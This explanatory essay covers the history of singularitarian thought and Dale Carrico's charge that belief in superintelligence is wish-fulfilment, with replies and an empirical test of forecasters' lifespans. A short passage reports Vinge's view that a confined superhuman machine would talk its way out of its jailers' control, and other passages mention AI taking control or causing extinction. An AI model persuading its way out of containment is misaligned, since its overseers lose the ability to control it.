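# The belief that a superintelligent AI will end history, and the charge that its advocates fall back on ordinary engineering

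## Who the singularitarians are and what they expect

A singularitarian is someone who expects the technological singularity and wants to bring it about or steer it. The singularity is the predicted point at which smarter-than-human intelligence changes the world in ways people cannot foresee. Most people who expect it think a computer will be the first to surpass human intelligence, though some have looked to brain implants or biology. Mathematicians, roboticists and science-fiction writers developed the idea in the second half of the twentieth century. Critics such as the rhetorician Dale Carrico think believers mistake a wish for a forecast.

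Artificial intelligence (AI) means both machines that do work for which people need intelligence and the field that builds them. For decades, nearly every AI system did one job, such as playing chess or diagnosing an infection. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that could do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that a person can. A superintelligence would far exceed the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. A chess program that no grandmaster can beat is not a superintelligence, because it can only play chess.

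Many early singularitarians came out of transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits such as ageing and death through technology. But a transhumanist may expect no singularity and hope that medicine alone will lengthen the human lifespan, and someone who expects the singularity may dread it.

### From Good's machine to the Singularity Institute

In 1951 Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, expected thinking machines to surpass human powers before long and eventually take control. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes his remark in a timeline of early arguments and dates the next step to 1959, when the statistician I. J. Good first described what he later called an "intelligence explosion".

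The version that people still quote came six years later. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, including the design of machines, so that it could build machines better than itself. It would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good opens the paper by asserting that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000, which was wrong, and that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which is a fair description of today's AI systems.

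Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, popularized the word "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA symposium that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". AI enthusiasts had already been making such promises for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023 without a superhuman machine, but four years remain until 2030.

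Vinge saw four ways the singularity might happen. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent on their own, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, a person and a computer might become so closely linked that the pair counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. He suspected that amplifying human intelligence would be much easier than building a mind from nothing, and he listed projects that any computer science department could have taken up in 1993, including better software for group work and chess teams that pair a person with a program. So in this founding text of the movement, Vinge already counted ordinary research on networks and interfaces as a way to the singularity.

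Vinge was less certain of the prediction than the famous line suggests. The 1993 essay describes what would happen if the prediction failed. Hardware progress would level off because engineers could no longer cope with the complexity of their own designs, leaving some very powerful machines but no runaway. In a talk to software engineers, Vinge (2005) advised against accepting "a single grand projection" and presented the singularity as one of four scenarios, alongside a collapse of computing, a plateau in hardware, and a world in which computers make law enforcement ubiquitous. He still thought the singularity was the most likely non-disastrous future.

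Vinge relied on Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, for the hardware trend behind the dates. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec compared the retina, the best understood large circuit in the human nervous system, with computer-vision programs that do the same job. He estimated that a billion computations per second would match the retina and, by extrapolation, that ten trillion would match a whole brain. Machine calculation had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century, so he expected hardware of human power in less than fifty years. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) used this trend to predict four generations of robots, each lasting about a decade. They would have the power of a reptile's brain from 2000, a mammal's from 2010, a primate's from 2020 and a human's from 2030. After 2050 robots could replace people in every essential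 task. The method assumes that computing power converts into ability at a fixed rate and that the software will be ready on time.

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and computer scientist, took this style of argument to a mass readership. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, asserted that the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years' worth of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The figure depends on the assumptions that progress has a single rate and that this rate doubles every decade. Ten years at twice the rate of 2000, ten at four times, and so on up to ten at 1,024 times, add up to a little over 20,000. (If the rate rises smoothly within each decade, the total is nearer 15,000.) Kurzweil forecast in 1999 that AGI would arrive in 2029. Orf (2026), in *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*, a *Popular Mechanics* column reprinted in Croatian,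 puts Kurzweil's singularity nineteen years away, in about 2045.

None of these people founded a movement, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, tried to. According to *Singularitarianism*, an entry in the wiki of LessWrong, the online community that later grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, Mark Plus coined the word "singularitarian" to mean someone who advocates the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity. On 1 January 2000, when he was twenty, Yudkowsky (2000) gave the word a stricter definition in *The Singularitarian Principles*. A singularitarian now had to believe that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and work towards it.

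Two further conditions in that document show how the movement wanted to be seen. Members had to treat the singularity as a natural event that people cause by technical means, and those who saw it in religious terms were supposed to keep quiet about that. The singularity also had to happen to everybody, so a person who wanted to become the first uploaded mind and leave the rest of humanity behind did not count as a singularitarian. Kurzweil later used the word much more loosely. *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, defines a singularitarian as anyone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it implies for their own life.

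Within months of the principles, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the founding to 27 July 2000. *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky's planning document of that period, sets a target date of 2010 and says 2005 would be better.

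Then the founders changed their minds about the danger. By its own account, the institute, called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013, turned most of its research in the early 2000s to what people now call alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend. It now considers that effort a failure. It expects human extinction as the default result of superintelligence, and it campaigns to halt AI development until someone has solved alignment. MIRI hardly fits the definition of a singularitarian that its co-founder wrote in 2000, since it no longer works to bring about the singularity. But it still expects the singularity and tries to steer it, and in that broader sense the word applies both to people who hope for the singularity and to people who fear it.

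### Three claims under one name

By 2007 the word "singularity" covered so many ideas that people in the same argument were often defending different things. In *Three Major Singularity Schools*, a post on MIRI's blog (MIRI, 2007), Yudkowsky sorted these ideas into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

Kurzweil's school is called accelerating change. Its core claim is that technological progress speeds up further progress, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. In the strong form of this claim, progress follows curves smooth enough for forecasters to predict the date AI will arrive.

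Vinge's school is called the event horizon, after the boundary of a black hole. Its adherents argue that all social and technical progress so far has come from human brains, and that a future produced by better ones will differ in kind. Their strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about that future. They reason that predicting the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, requires playing chess as well as Deep Blue. Predicting what a superhuman mind would do would likewise require being as intelligent as that mind.

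Good and Yudkowsky belong to the intelligence explosion school. The idea is that intelligence produces technology, which can in turn produce greater intelligence, creating a feedback loop. The strong form of the claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that the process rapidly reaches superintelligence before physical limits stop it.

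The core claims support one another, but the strong ones are incompatible. Some people predict what 2099 will be like by extending the historical growth of computing power past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This contradicts Vinge, who holds that no such prediction is possible, and Good, because progress would no longer follow the old curve after an intelligence explosion. A believer who cites Kurzweil's graphs, Vinge's wall and Good's loop together therefore has a weaker case than someone who defends any one of them.

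The claim most worth testing is the intelligence explosion. Kurzweil's acceleration could go on for a long time without an abrupt break, and Vinge's horizon appears only after somebody has built a superhuman mind. Good's loop is supposed to lead from present machines to that mind, and researchers can measure parts of it, above all how much AI systems now contribute to building better AI systems.

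### What it would mean for history to end

People were talking about an ending before any of the three schools existed. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in the 1950s in which John von Neumann, a pioneer of the electronic computer, spoke of an approaching "essential singularity" beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Ulam's account doesn't specify what would stop, and later writers have given at least four different answers, often several in the same essay.

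Physical extinction of the human race is the plainest way a superintelligence could end history. Vinge listed it as one possibility and added that it might not be the scariest. Yudkowsky acknowledged the risk even in his hopeful manifesto of 2000, writing that superintelligences with no particular fondness for humanity might leave people "broken up into spare atoms".

People might also survive but lose control of their affairs. Vinge thought that a machine of the kind Good imagined would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also thought that locking it up would fail, because a mind thinking a million times faster than its jailers would eventually talk its way out. Moravec was more relaxed about being overtaken. In *The Universal Robot*, humans keep the earth as a subsidised nature preserve while the machines expand into the rest of the universe. In the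 1994 paper, human voters keep robot companies obedient through taxes and built-in laws, so history in the political sense continues.

A third ending is the end of scarcity and death. Moravec proposed paying everybody a pension from the profits of robot industry, by "gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth". He also described an operation in which a robot surgeon replaces a brain with a computer simulation, layer by layer, while the patient stays awake. Kurzweil wrote that people would be able to live as long as they wanted, which he distinguished from living for ever. *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* (Gefen, 2026) reports that he now expects medicine within about six years to add at least a year of healthy life for every year that passes, and that scientists are intrigued but far from convinced. Vinge also thought immortality achievable, but doubted that anyone could enjoy it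 unchanged. He expected that after a few thousand years a mind of fixed capacity would resemble a repeating tape loop, while a mind that kept growing would eventually have little in common with the person it started as.

Finally, the singularity may end only people's ability to see ahead. Vinge reported that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future", and said in the 2005 talk that the word "singularity" need not mean that anything becomes infinite. Kurzweil agreed that growth rates would stay finite, and thought history would appear to rupture only to people who had not enhanced themselves.

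Each of these endings needs different evidence, and people have different motives for believing in each. The suspicion that people believe in the singularity because they want it fits the promise of endless life far better than the warning of extinction. A critic who has answered that promise still has to address the warning.

### The idea's standing, 2007 to 2026

In 2007 singularitarians were a small subculture with a mailing list, a blog and an annual conference, and they knew how they looked to outsiders. Yudkowsky's post on the three schools ends by mocking a fourth meaning that newspaper readers kept reinventing, in which the Singularity is a "geek religion" whose crazy nerds await some unspecified huge nerd thing. Outsiders were often no kinder. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, a science journalist who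 interviewed him in 2008 compared singularitarian beliefs to a geneticist's belief in the resurrection of Jesus, as examples of "preposterous" things that smart people believe.

The heads of the leading AI laboratories now use the same vocabulary. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay that describes the company as, before anything else, a superintelligence research company. By November 2026 the singularity was an ordinary topic for a business magazine. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) collected views on it from six executives, researchers, futurists and philosophers, and named Altman and Kurzweil in the headline. Executives who sell AI have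 commercial reasons to call it momentous, so their agreement is weak evidence that the event is coming. But a critic's opponents, who in 2007 were the members of a mailing list, now include some of the best-funded companies in the world.

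## How the wish-fulfilment critique works

Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric at the University of California, Berkeley, argued with singularitarians for years on his blog, *Amor Mundi*. From 2004 to 2008 he was a fellow of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank with many transhumanists, which published some of his attacks on their ideas. His wish-fulfilment critique is that people believe in the singularity because they want what it promises. He calls what they want "superlative", meaning that believers have inflated ordinary technical goals into godlike ones.

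### From omniscience to superintelligence

Theologians have traditionally described God as all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good. Carrico (2007), in *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology*, paired each attribute with something technology enthusiasts hope for. He treats superintelligence as the modern version of omniscience, superlongevity (a greatly extended or endless life) as that of omnipotence, and superabundance (plenty for everybody) as that of perfect goodness. In the blog version, *A Superlative Schema* (2007), he later widened superlongevity to "supercapacitation", which covers enhanced powers of every kind. Carrico's journal article *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains* (2013) names the everyday problems he thinks believers seize on and exaggerate.

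| Divine attribute | Superlative aim | Everyday problem |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscience | Superintelligence | Network security and user-friendly software |
| Omnipotence | Supercapacitation, including superlongevity | Medical research and access to healthcare |
| Omnibenevolence | Superabundance | Administration of general welfare |

Carrico thinks that people understand the word "superintelligence" only because they already know what it is to find things out and check them, and that it excites them because it revives the old theological idea of a mind that knows everything. In his view, believers in superintelligence, many of them militant atheists, deny the religious source of their excitement and neglect the everyday work that gives the word its meaning.

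Carrico also thinks the superlative aims inherit old contradictions in the idea of God. A being that can do anything seems unable to know everything in advance, and a God who is good, knowing and powerful is hard to reconcile with the state of the world. This is the weakest part of the argument, because a superintelligence does not have to know everything and so involves no such contradiction. The novelist Damien Broderick had made a similar point about immortality on a transhumanist mailing list, in a message that a reader copied under Carrico's schema. Broderick wrote that if "immortal" means unable to die, then nothing made of parts can be immortal. Someone who only wants to stop ageing is asking for much less.

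Carrico grants that no technology could deliver literally divine powers. He says people picture a tamer version of them, the way a child pictures God as an old man with a long beard in a stone chair. He therefore has to show that, psychologically, the tamer version attracts people because of the divine original.

Some of the people Carrico criticised openly embraced all three aims, including the transhumanist writer Michael Anissimov. He thought they were extremely hard to achieve, and possibly out of reach for people now living, but worth trying for. Carrico replied that they are not really goals, because they give no guidance about what to do next.

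### Fear and fellowship

Carrico thinks a "deep fear of finitude and contingency" lies behind the wish for godlike powers, and that the unsettling pace of technical change makes this fear worse. In his view, believers want to escape error, dependence on other people and death. In extracts reprinted in the P2P Foundation's *The political critique of superlativism*, he puts this in Freud's terms. The pleasure principle is the mind's demand for immediate satisfaction, and the reality principle is its learned acceptance of limits and delay. Carrico considers superabundance an infantile refusal of the reality principle. He also reads the wish politically. If there were plenty of everything, nobody would have to settle conflicting wants with other people, and he suspects this is a large part of the attraction.

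Wishes alone cannot explain why some singularitarians expect extinction. Carrico's answer, in the P2P Foundation's *The necessary critique of transhumanism*, is that disruptive technology stirs up both panic about being powerless and greed for unlimited power. On this view, people who dread a murderous machine and people who long for a kindly one share the same obsession. This is ingenious, but it makes the diagnosis very hard to refute, because if hope and fear both count as symptoms, only indifference could count against it. Carrico's evidence is his reading, as a trained critic of rhetoric, of what singularitarians wrote, and he offers no interviews or surveys.

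Carrico thinks the belief also serves the group. A person who expects to live for ever inside a computer gets little encouragement from the neighbours and looks for it among fellow believers. Carrico spells the word "sub(cult)ure" to suggest a cult. In a post of April 2009, which appears on the same page as *Superlative Strategery* (2009), he describes the technical-sounding talk of such groups as "shared public rituals" that make an imagined future feel real. In his view, members come to identify with posthumans who do not exist and lose interest in the people they live among. Yudkowsky's principles of 2000, which set conditions for who counted as a singularitarian, fit this description fairly well.

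Carrico's favourite insult was "Robot Cultist". An anonymous reader of *A Superlative Schema* warned against applying it to anyone who thinks that human-level AI is possible, likely within the century and extremely important, since a person can hold that view without joining any group.

Carrico, an atheist, treats religious belief much as he treats taste in art, and objects only when people pass it off as science or impose it as politics. His exchange with Giulio Prisco, a transhumanist writer, shows both this attitude and its limits. Prisco expected people to learn to upload minds, copying them from brains into computers, by the end of this century or in the next. That was too late for him, so he had arranged for a cryonics organisation to freeze his body, reasoning that any chance is better than none. He wrote that the prospect of uploading made him happy for his grandchildren. In a reply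 that the IEET published, Carrico shortened this to say that the belief made Prisco happy, and exclaimed "Honesty, at last!" The words he dropped are awkward for Carrico because they show that Prisco was looking forward to something he did not expect to live to see.

Elsewhere Prisco accepted the charge and asked what was wrong with wishful thinking. He said it keeps a swimmer going when the shore is almost too far away to see. He also insisted that he and like-minded transhumanists make plans, not predictions. That means he doesn't have to defend a date, but he still needs some reason to think the plans can work, just as the swimmer needs some reason to think there is a shore.

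### Symptoms instead of predictions

Carrico reasons that if believers are expressing fears and wishes, arguing with them about dates misses the point, and a critic should read them as one reads a novel or a patient's dream. His 2007 blog post *Why Pay Attention to Marginal Techno Discourses?* explains that he studies such small groups because extreme believers say plainly what respectable people only half think. He compares this to studying Ayn Rand's novels to understand free-market politicians who may never have opened them. The Extropians, a transhumanist group of the 1990s, interested him mainly as a concentrated form of the dot-com boom. By 2013 he had developed this into a general theory of forecasting, arguing that corporate think tanks and TED talks peddle a milder version of the singularitarian dream.

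In *Debating Singularitarians*, a post of 29 October 2007 replying to Anissimov, he denies being certain that the superintelligence scenarios cannot come to pass. He does not utterly discount the 5 per cent risk of catastrophe that his opponents liked to cite, though he is sure they made the number up. He complains that they have not earned a technical discussion, because they cannot define "intelligence" or "friendliness" to the satisfaction of people outside the movement.

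This is an odd place to stop, because a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe would matter far more than the psychology of the people who first mentioned it. Carrico's practical answer is that software can already do serious harm through malicious programs, automated weapons and surveillance, and that people who work on those problems should deal with them as they arise. In the P2P Foundation extracts he goes further and says that if a machine intelligence ever did arrive, it would come out of a long series of piecemeal struggles over everyday technical questions, and early speculation could not have clarified any of them.

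That is itself a prediction, and it holds only if the technology arrives slowly enough for the piecemeal struggles to take place. Believers in an intelligence explosion deny that it will.

Although Carrico insists on treating the belief as a symptom, he also makes other factual claims. In the 2013 article he writes that the champions of AI have only ever failed, that the brain is more like a gland than a computer, and that nobody should expect Moore's law to produce a superintelligence any more than a growing pile of abacuses would. (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.) The remark about failure was a fair jibe at decades of missed predictions. It is harder to defend now, and a critic who repeats it has to explain why the systems of the 2020s do not count as successes.

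### The political objection

Carrico regards his argument as political first and technical second. *The Anti-Democratizing Politics of Superlativity* (2008) lists six complaints, essentially about money and power. Talk of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, gives people an excuse to bypass democratic politics, because an emergency leaves no time for voting. A constant emphasis on security and robotics helps justify military research budgets. Images of apocalypse frighten the public, as authoritarian governments like to do. A small group that believes it must save the world tends to think everyone else is too ignorant to consult.

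Carrico's best writing about the fundraising is a parody. A blogger called Roko had compared transhumanists to the lookout in a ship's crow's nest, who may be mistaken about what is on the horizon but deserves a hearing. Carrico replied by inventing "goofog", a deadly brown vapour from a mad professor's jungle laboratory, and an institute that needs a billion dollars to stop it. The institute admits that the story is probably nonsense, but asks the listener to suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that it is true and that a billion people would die. If the listener hesitates, the fundraiser raises the toll to two billion, then five. Meanwhile, treatable diseases go untreated and nobody builds renewable power stations.

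The parody works well against a fundraiser who has only a small probability and a large death toll, since the speaker can make up both, but not against someone who has evidence for the probability. Nobody has ever given a reason to believe in goofog, whereas Good and his successors gave an argument, sound or not, for expecting machines to improve themselves. Judging the parody therefore requires asking how likely the event is, which Carrico declined to discuss.

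The anonymous reader of the schema also objected to Carrico that decisions today often depend on a picture of the far future. If children who are now five have a substantial chance of living for a thousand years and people of fifty do not, that is a reason to put more effort into saving five-year-olds. Carrico answered that he had nothing against foresight, but wanted it to start from present problems and disagreements and to produce many scenarios instead of one distant destination. This is sensible advice about method, but it leaves open what a health ministry should do with a well-supported long-range forecast.

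A reader of the 2008 post objected that people can misuse any warning in the way Carrico describes, including warnings about global warming or nuclear weapons. The reader also asked for cases in which transhumanists had advocated bypassing democracy, but the six complaints include no such case.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion at Manhattan College, provided better evidence of political influence. His *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010) reports that Kurzweil spoke to Congress in favour of federal spending on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. The resulting 2003 law reflected worries about hyperintelligent machines. In 2007 a congressional committee discussed the singularity in a report on nanotechnology, and soon afterwards Kurzweil's Singularity University opened on a NASA research park with money from Google. Geraci credits advocacy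 by Kurzweil and others with a doubling of federal nanotechnology spending, though he does not separate Kurzweil's part from that of scientists and companies who wanted the money for more ordinary reasons. These cases support Carrico's complaint about funding but give little support to his complaint about democracy, since testifying before an elected legislature is a normal part of democratic politics.

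### A physicist's version

Richard Jones, a physicist who works on nanotechnology, joined the argument in the same week of October 2007. He criticised molecular manufacturing, the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal to build almost anything cheaply by having tiny machines place atoms one at a time. Many transhumanists counted on it to deliver superabundance. In *The uses and abuses of speculative futurism*, Jones wrote that they did not realise how few informed outsiders found the full proposal plausible. He quoted the physicist Don Eigler, who said that every practising scientist he knew thought Drexler's contributions wrong at best. Jones could explain the transhumanists' attachment to the idea only as a mixture of "group-think and wishful thinking".

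Jones sounds like Carrico here but argues in the opposite order. He first concludes, as a specialist, that Drexler's machines are implausible, and then asks why people believe in them anyway. Carrico starts with the wish and never settles the technical question. Jones's order is safer because it gives a technical reason to doubt the belief before explaining it psychologically. It also limits his verdict, which depends on his technical judgment of each technology. He was much milder about artificial general intelligence than about Drexler's machines, saying only that it needs conceptual breakthroughs whose nature and timing nobody can predict.

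Anissimov protested that transhumanists consider the whole range of new technologies and are not committed to a few outcomes. He urged any transhumanist with an emotional attachment to a particular outcome to drop it at once. Jones credited him with seeing the danger but suspected him of "sanewashing", Carrico's word for making a movement look more reasonable than most of its members are. An irritated commenter called Brian then applied the advice to the critics. If attachments disqualify people, he said, Carrico should give up his guaranteed minimum income and Jones his own line of nanotechnology. Brian's objection is fair, because critics also have hopes and careers, and an argument from motive that works against transhumanists works against them too.

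Jones thought the transhumanists showed too little imagination, though others had accused them of letting their imaginations run wild. He saw a single picture of the future that was beginning to look dated. He was willing to use such pictures as thought experiments and borrowed a rule from the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who says that philosophers take improbable scenarios seriously enough to learn from them but not seriously enough to believe them.

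Jones later collected his essays in a free e-book, *Against Transhumanism*. In a comment on *Transhumanism*, Jones's post announcing the book, Prisco remarked that Jones seemed open to the possibility that even the boldest transhumanist hopes might eventually come true. Prisco added that neither of them thought the technologies were imminent. They disagreed less about the science than about how it is reasonable to respond to a remote possibility.

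### Apocalypse without God

Geraci, whose main interest was religion, coined the name "Apocalyptic AI" for a group of popular science books, chiefly by Moravec and Kurzweil. He compared them with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses such as 1 Enoch and the Book of Revelation. In those texts, good people suffer in a corrupt world, but God has already decided to replace it soon with a perfect kingdom, where the saved will live for ever in glorified bodies. In Moravec's and Kurzweil's books, people suffer because they learn slowly, forget quickly and die early. Evolution, instead of God, guarantees that they will soon escape these limits and live for ever as software in a virtual world. Even the dead may return, as simulations detailed enough to pass for the originals.

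Carrico attributes the resemblance to fear, while Geraci attributes it to culture. Geraci argues that Western writers inherited the pattern from their religious surroundings, whether or not they believe in God. He compares this with Japan, where Shinto holds that both natural and manufactured objects have spiritual power. In the early days of industrial robots, Japanese factories often had Shinto priests perform a ceremony when the machines arrived. In popular writing about robots, Japanese writers gave them a place in the existing world and did not promise an escape from the body.

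He is also more careful than Carrico about what the parallel implies, and says the religious pattern deserves public discussion "regardless of whether those theologies make accurate predictions". The parallel does not extend to everyone who expects a superintelligence. Good's 1965 argument does not include uploading or resurrection of the dead, and Vinge treated the singularity as one of four scenarios rather than as foreordained.

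Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, does not deny the religious source of his beliefs. He writes openly of a God who goes on growing in knowledge and power, and hopes to join in that growth. In *A Non-Superlative Disagreement on Human Finitude*, Cannon (2008) called Carrico's blog remarkably insightful and agreed that nobody ever experiences an absolute superlative. But he had never experienced an absolute limit either, and he declined to share what he called Carrico's "faith in human finitude". Carrico's account of a wish fits Cannon even though his account of a hidden theology does not, since Cannon says that he desires "superlative life" and works towards it.

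The charge that such beliefs are religious has also become a routine insult. The physicist and neuroscientist Àlex Gómez-Marín called transhumanism a false religion and an "AI death cult". Cannon (2024) replied in *A False Account of Transhumanism* that people have said the same of every religion large enough to attract critics.

### From the fear of death to the love of money

John Horgan, a science journalist, was the token sceptic at the 2008 Singularity Summit, where he debated Kurzweil in front of several hundred believers. He treated it all as a harmless joke then, but in *The Singularity Cult* (Horgan, 2025) he says it now scares him. ChatGPT surprised him, and some of the richest men in the world have since adopted some version of the singularity and befriended President Trump. He still thinks science has hit its limits, and repeats that there has been no breakthrough against cancer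 since 2008. That claim is hard to reconcile with the immune therapies that doctors have used since 2011, which keep some patients with advanced melanoma alive for years.

Horgan relies on *More Everything Forever* (2025) by Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics, for his account of the motives. Becker asks whether superintelligence, immortality and the colonization of space are feasible and desirable, and what their promoters want. One of his answers is endless growth. In a talk, he played a clip of Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, calling stasis the greatest problem facing humanity, because people who stay on Earth will eventually have to cap their numbers and energy use. Becker also describes a more personal motive. Kurzweil's father died when Kurzweil was in his early twenties, and Kurzweil hopes to bring him back as a computer simulation. This is the most direct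 evidence for the wish-fulfilment critique, since Kurzweil has talked about this hope himself, but it concerns one man, and many people who expect a superintelligence have no such plan.

Horgan describes singularitarians as winners who want to go on winning and see no point in making billions if they must grow old and die like everyone else, whereas Carrico describes them as frightened people looking for comfort. Horgan quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying that climate change will not be particularly difficult to address once there is a really powerful superintelligence, and points out that the data centres needed to build one use a great deal of energy and water. This is at least close to the kind of case that Carrico's reader asked for in 2008 and did not get, because the head of a large company is offering a future machine as the answer to a problem that governments have to deal with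 now.

Carrico's psychological diagnosis explains only the advocates who believe their own claims. The artist and scholar Grba (2025) traces speculation about AI partly to vague theory and to the worldviews of the people involved, but also to opportunism, under the slogan "fake it till you make it". Someone who talks up superintelligence to raise capital need not believe in it. Carrico himself allowed in 2007 that the people selling the singularity might be earnest or cynical.

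Believers can share the critique's political worry without accepting its psychological explanation. David Wood, a British futurist, writes in *The Oligarch Control Problem* (2025) that AI can bring about "superabundance", with clean energy, healthy food, secure housing and healthcare for all, in a life better than the paradises that philosophers and religions have imagined. This promise fits Carrico's critique closely, but Wood uses it to introduce a warning. He thinks humanity faces catastrophe both from a superintelligence that does not share its makers' aims and from the handful of people who will control the systems that come just before it. He says the second danger deserves just as much attention as the first.

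## Whether wishes explain the forecasts

Even if Carrico is right that singularitarians expect a superintelligence because they want what it promises, they could still be correct. Wanting a technology may even help the forecast come true, since the people who want a machine are the ones who try to build it. A critic who shows that the forecast comes from a wish therefore still has to give reasons to doubt it.

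### What a motive can prove

The idea of wish-fulfilment comes from Sigmund Freud, who applied it to religion in *The Future of an Illusion* (1927). Freud distinguished illusions from errors. Aristotle's belief that vermin develop out of dung was an error, but no wish lay behind it. Columbus's belief that he had found a new sea route to India was an illusion, because he so badly wanted to find one. For Freud, a belief is an illusion when a wish plays a prominent part in causing it, whether or not the belief is true. A poor girl may have the illusion that a prince will come and marry her, and Freud remarked that "some such cases have occurred". He also mentioned the alchemists' hope of making gold, which chemists of his day no longer thought impossible. (Physicists have since turned tiny amounts of other metals into gold, at absurd expense.)

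By this definition, the forecast of a singularity could be an illusion and still come true. Someone who concludes that the forecast is false just because people wish for it commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its origin. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail, and benzene does have a ring structure, even though dreams are poor evidence about chemistry.

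Freud thought the wish was a reason for suspicion. He found it odd that religious doctrine should be "just as we should wish it ourselves". That suspicion is reasonable if the wish would have produced the belief whether or not it was true, because a person's belief is evidence only if that person would have been less likely to hold it had it been false. Suppose a listener gives a prediction a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, and then hears a forecaster endorse it. If the forecaster would endorse it 80 per cent of the time when it is true and 20 per cent of the time when it is false, the odds rise fourfold to 4 to 9, a chance of about 31 per cent. If the forecaster wants it so badly that he would endorse it whatever the evidence, the chance stays at 10 per cent. Finding the wish therefore removes the support that the endorsement had given, but it doesn't make the prediction less likely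 than it was before the endorsement.

A speaker's wishes also don't affect an argument that the listener can check independently. The blogger Scott Alexander made this complaint in *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future* (2017), a reply to the Boston Review essay *Know Thy Futurist*. The essay sorted futurists by whether they were optimists and whether they believed in a singularity. In Alexander's hostile summary, it described each group's wealth, sex and race in detail but never addressed whether a singularity would happen. The essay also claimed that an average person would see no difference between the futurists' singularity and a world where automated decisions already put them at a disadvantage. Alexander replied that people would notice a bad singularity because it would kill them.

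He compared the essay to a 1733 novel about the year 1999 by Samuel Madden, an Anglican clergyman in Ireland. In the novel, people in 1999 send letters back in time, mainly to say that Catholics are still bad. Their world has no new technology and much the same politics as 1733.

Alexander's rule that a critic should judge a forecast by its content works only if the forecast contains an argument. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute reviewed decades of published forecasts and found that a surprising number used no models or data. Some rested openly on the forecaster's feelings. Armstrong and Sotala suggested asking whether a forecast would sound equally convincing from the Archbishop of Canterbury, Warren Buffett or the Unabomber. If it would, it contains an argument that people can examine.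 Otherwise, the listener is relying on the forecaster's judgment, so it is fair to ask what the forecaster wants.

### Just inside a lifetime

If people predict the singularity because they are afraid of dying, they should expect it within their own lifetimes, and older forecasters should predict earlier dates. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to upload their minds and expected the technology fairly soon. For a 1993 talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea", she compared the dates that people had publicly predicted for mind uploading with the years in which they would turn seventy, and found that they matched.

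Maes did not keep her data. Her colleague Rodney Brooks retold the story in a book, and Kevin Kelly of Wired magazine turned it into a law, which he named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. Kelly's *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007) states that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the forecaster's own lifetime. Kelly's chart of singularity forecasts gives this little support. Only half of the dates fell within the forecaster's lifetime, even assuming that everybody lives to 100. Kelly also suggested that people place whatever they can imagine before their own death because they find it hard to imagine the world after it, an explanation that does not involve wishes.

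The law looks stronger than it is when judged by famous forecasters. Kurzweil would be 81 at his forecast date of 2029, Good 83 in 2000, and Vinge 85 in 2030, the latest year in his range. But Yudkowsky's target was 2010, when he would be 30. A fair test has to include obscure forecasters too, as Armstrong and Sotala's database did.

Researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI from literature published since 1950, and 95 of them gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint where the forecaster gave a range. For 55 of them, the forecaster's date of death could be estimated. If people predicted that AI would arrive at the very end of their own lives, the gap between the predicted date and the expected death should usually be close to zero. Armstrong and Sotala found that only 12 of the 55 forecasts,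 or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the expected death.

An earlier version of the test, in Armstrong's post *AI timeline predictions* (2012), counted each forecaster once and assumed a lifespan of 80 years. Six of 37 forecasts fell within the five-year margin. In the comments Sotala listed all 37 gaps, and the list supports Kelly slightly more than the summary does. Nine forecasters expected AI in the last ten years of their lives, three in the ten years before that, and five in the ten years after. With so few cases, this could easily be chance.

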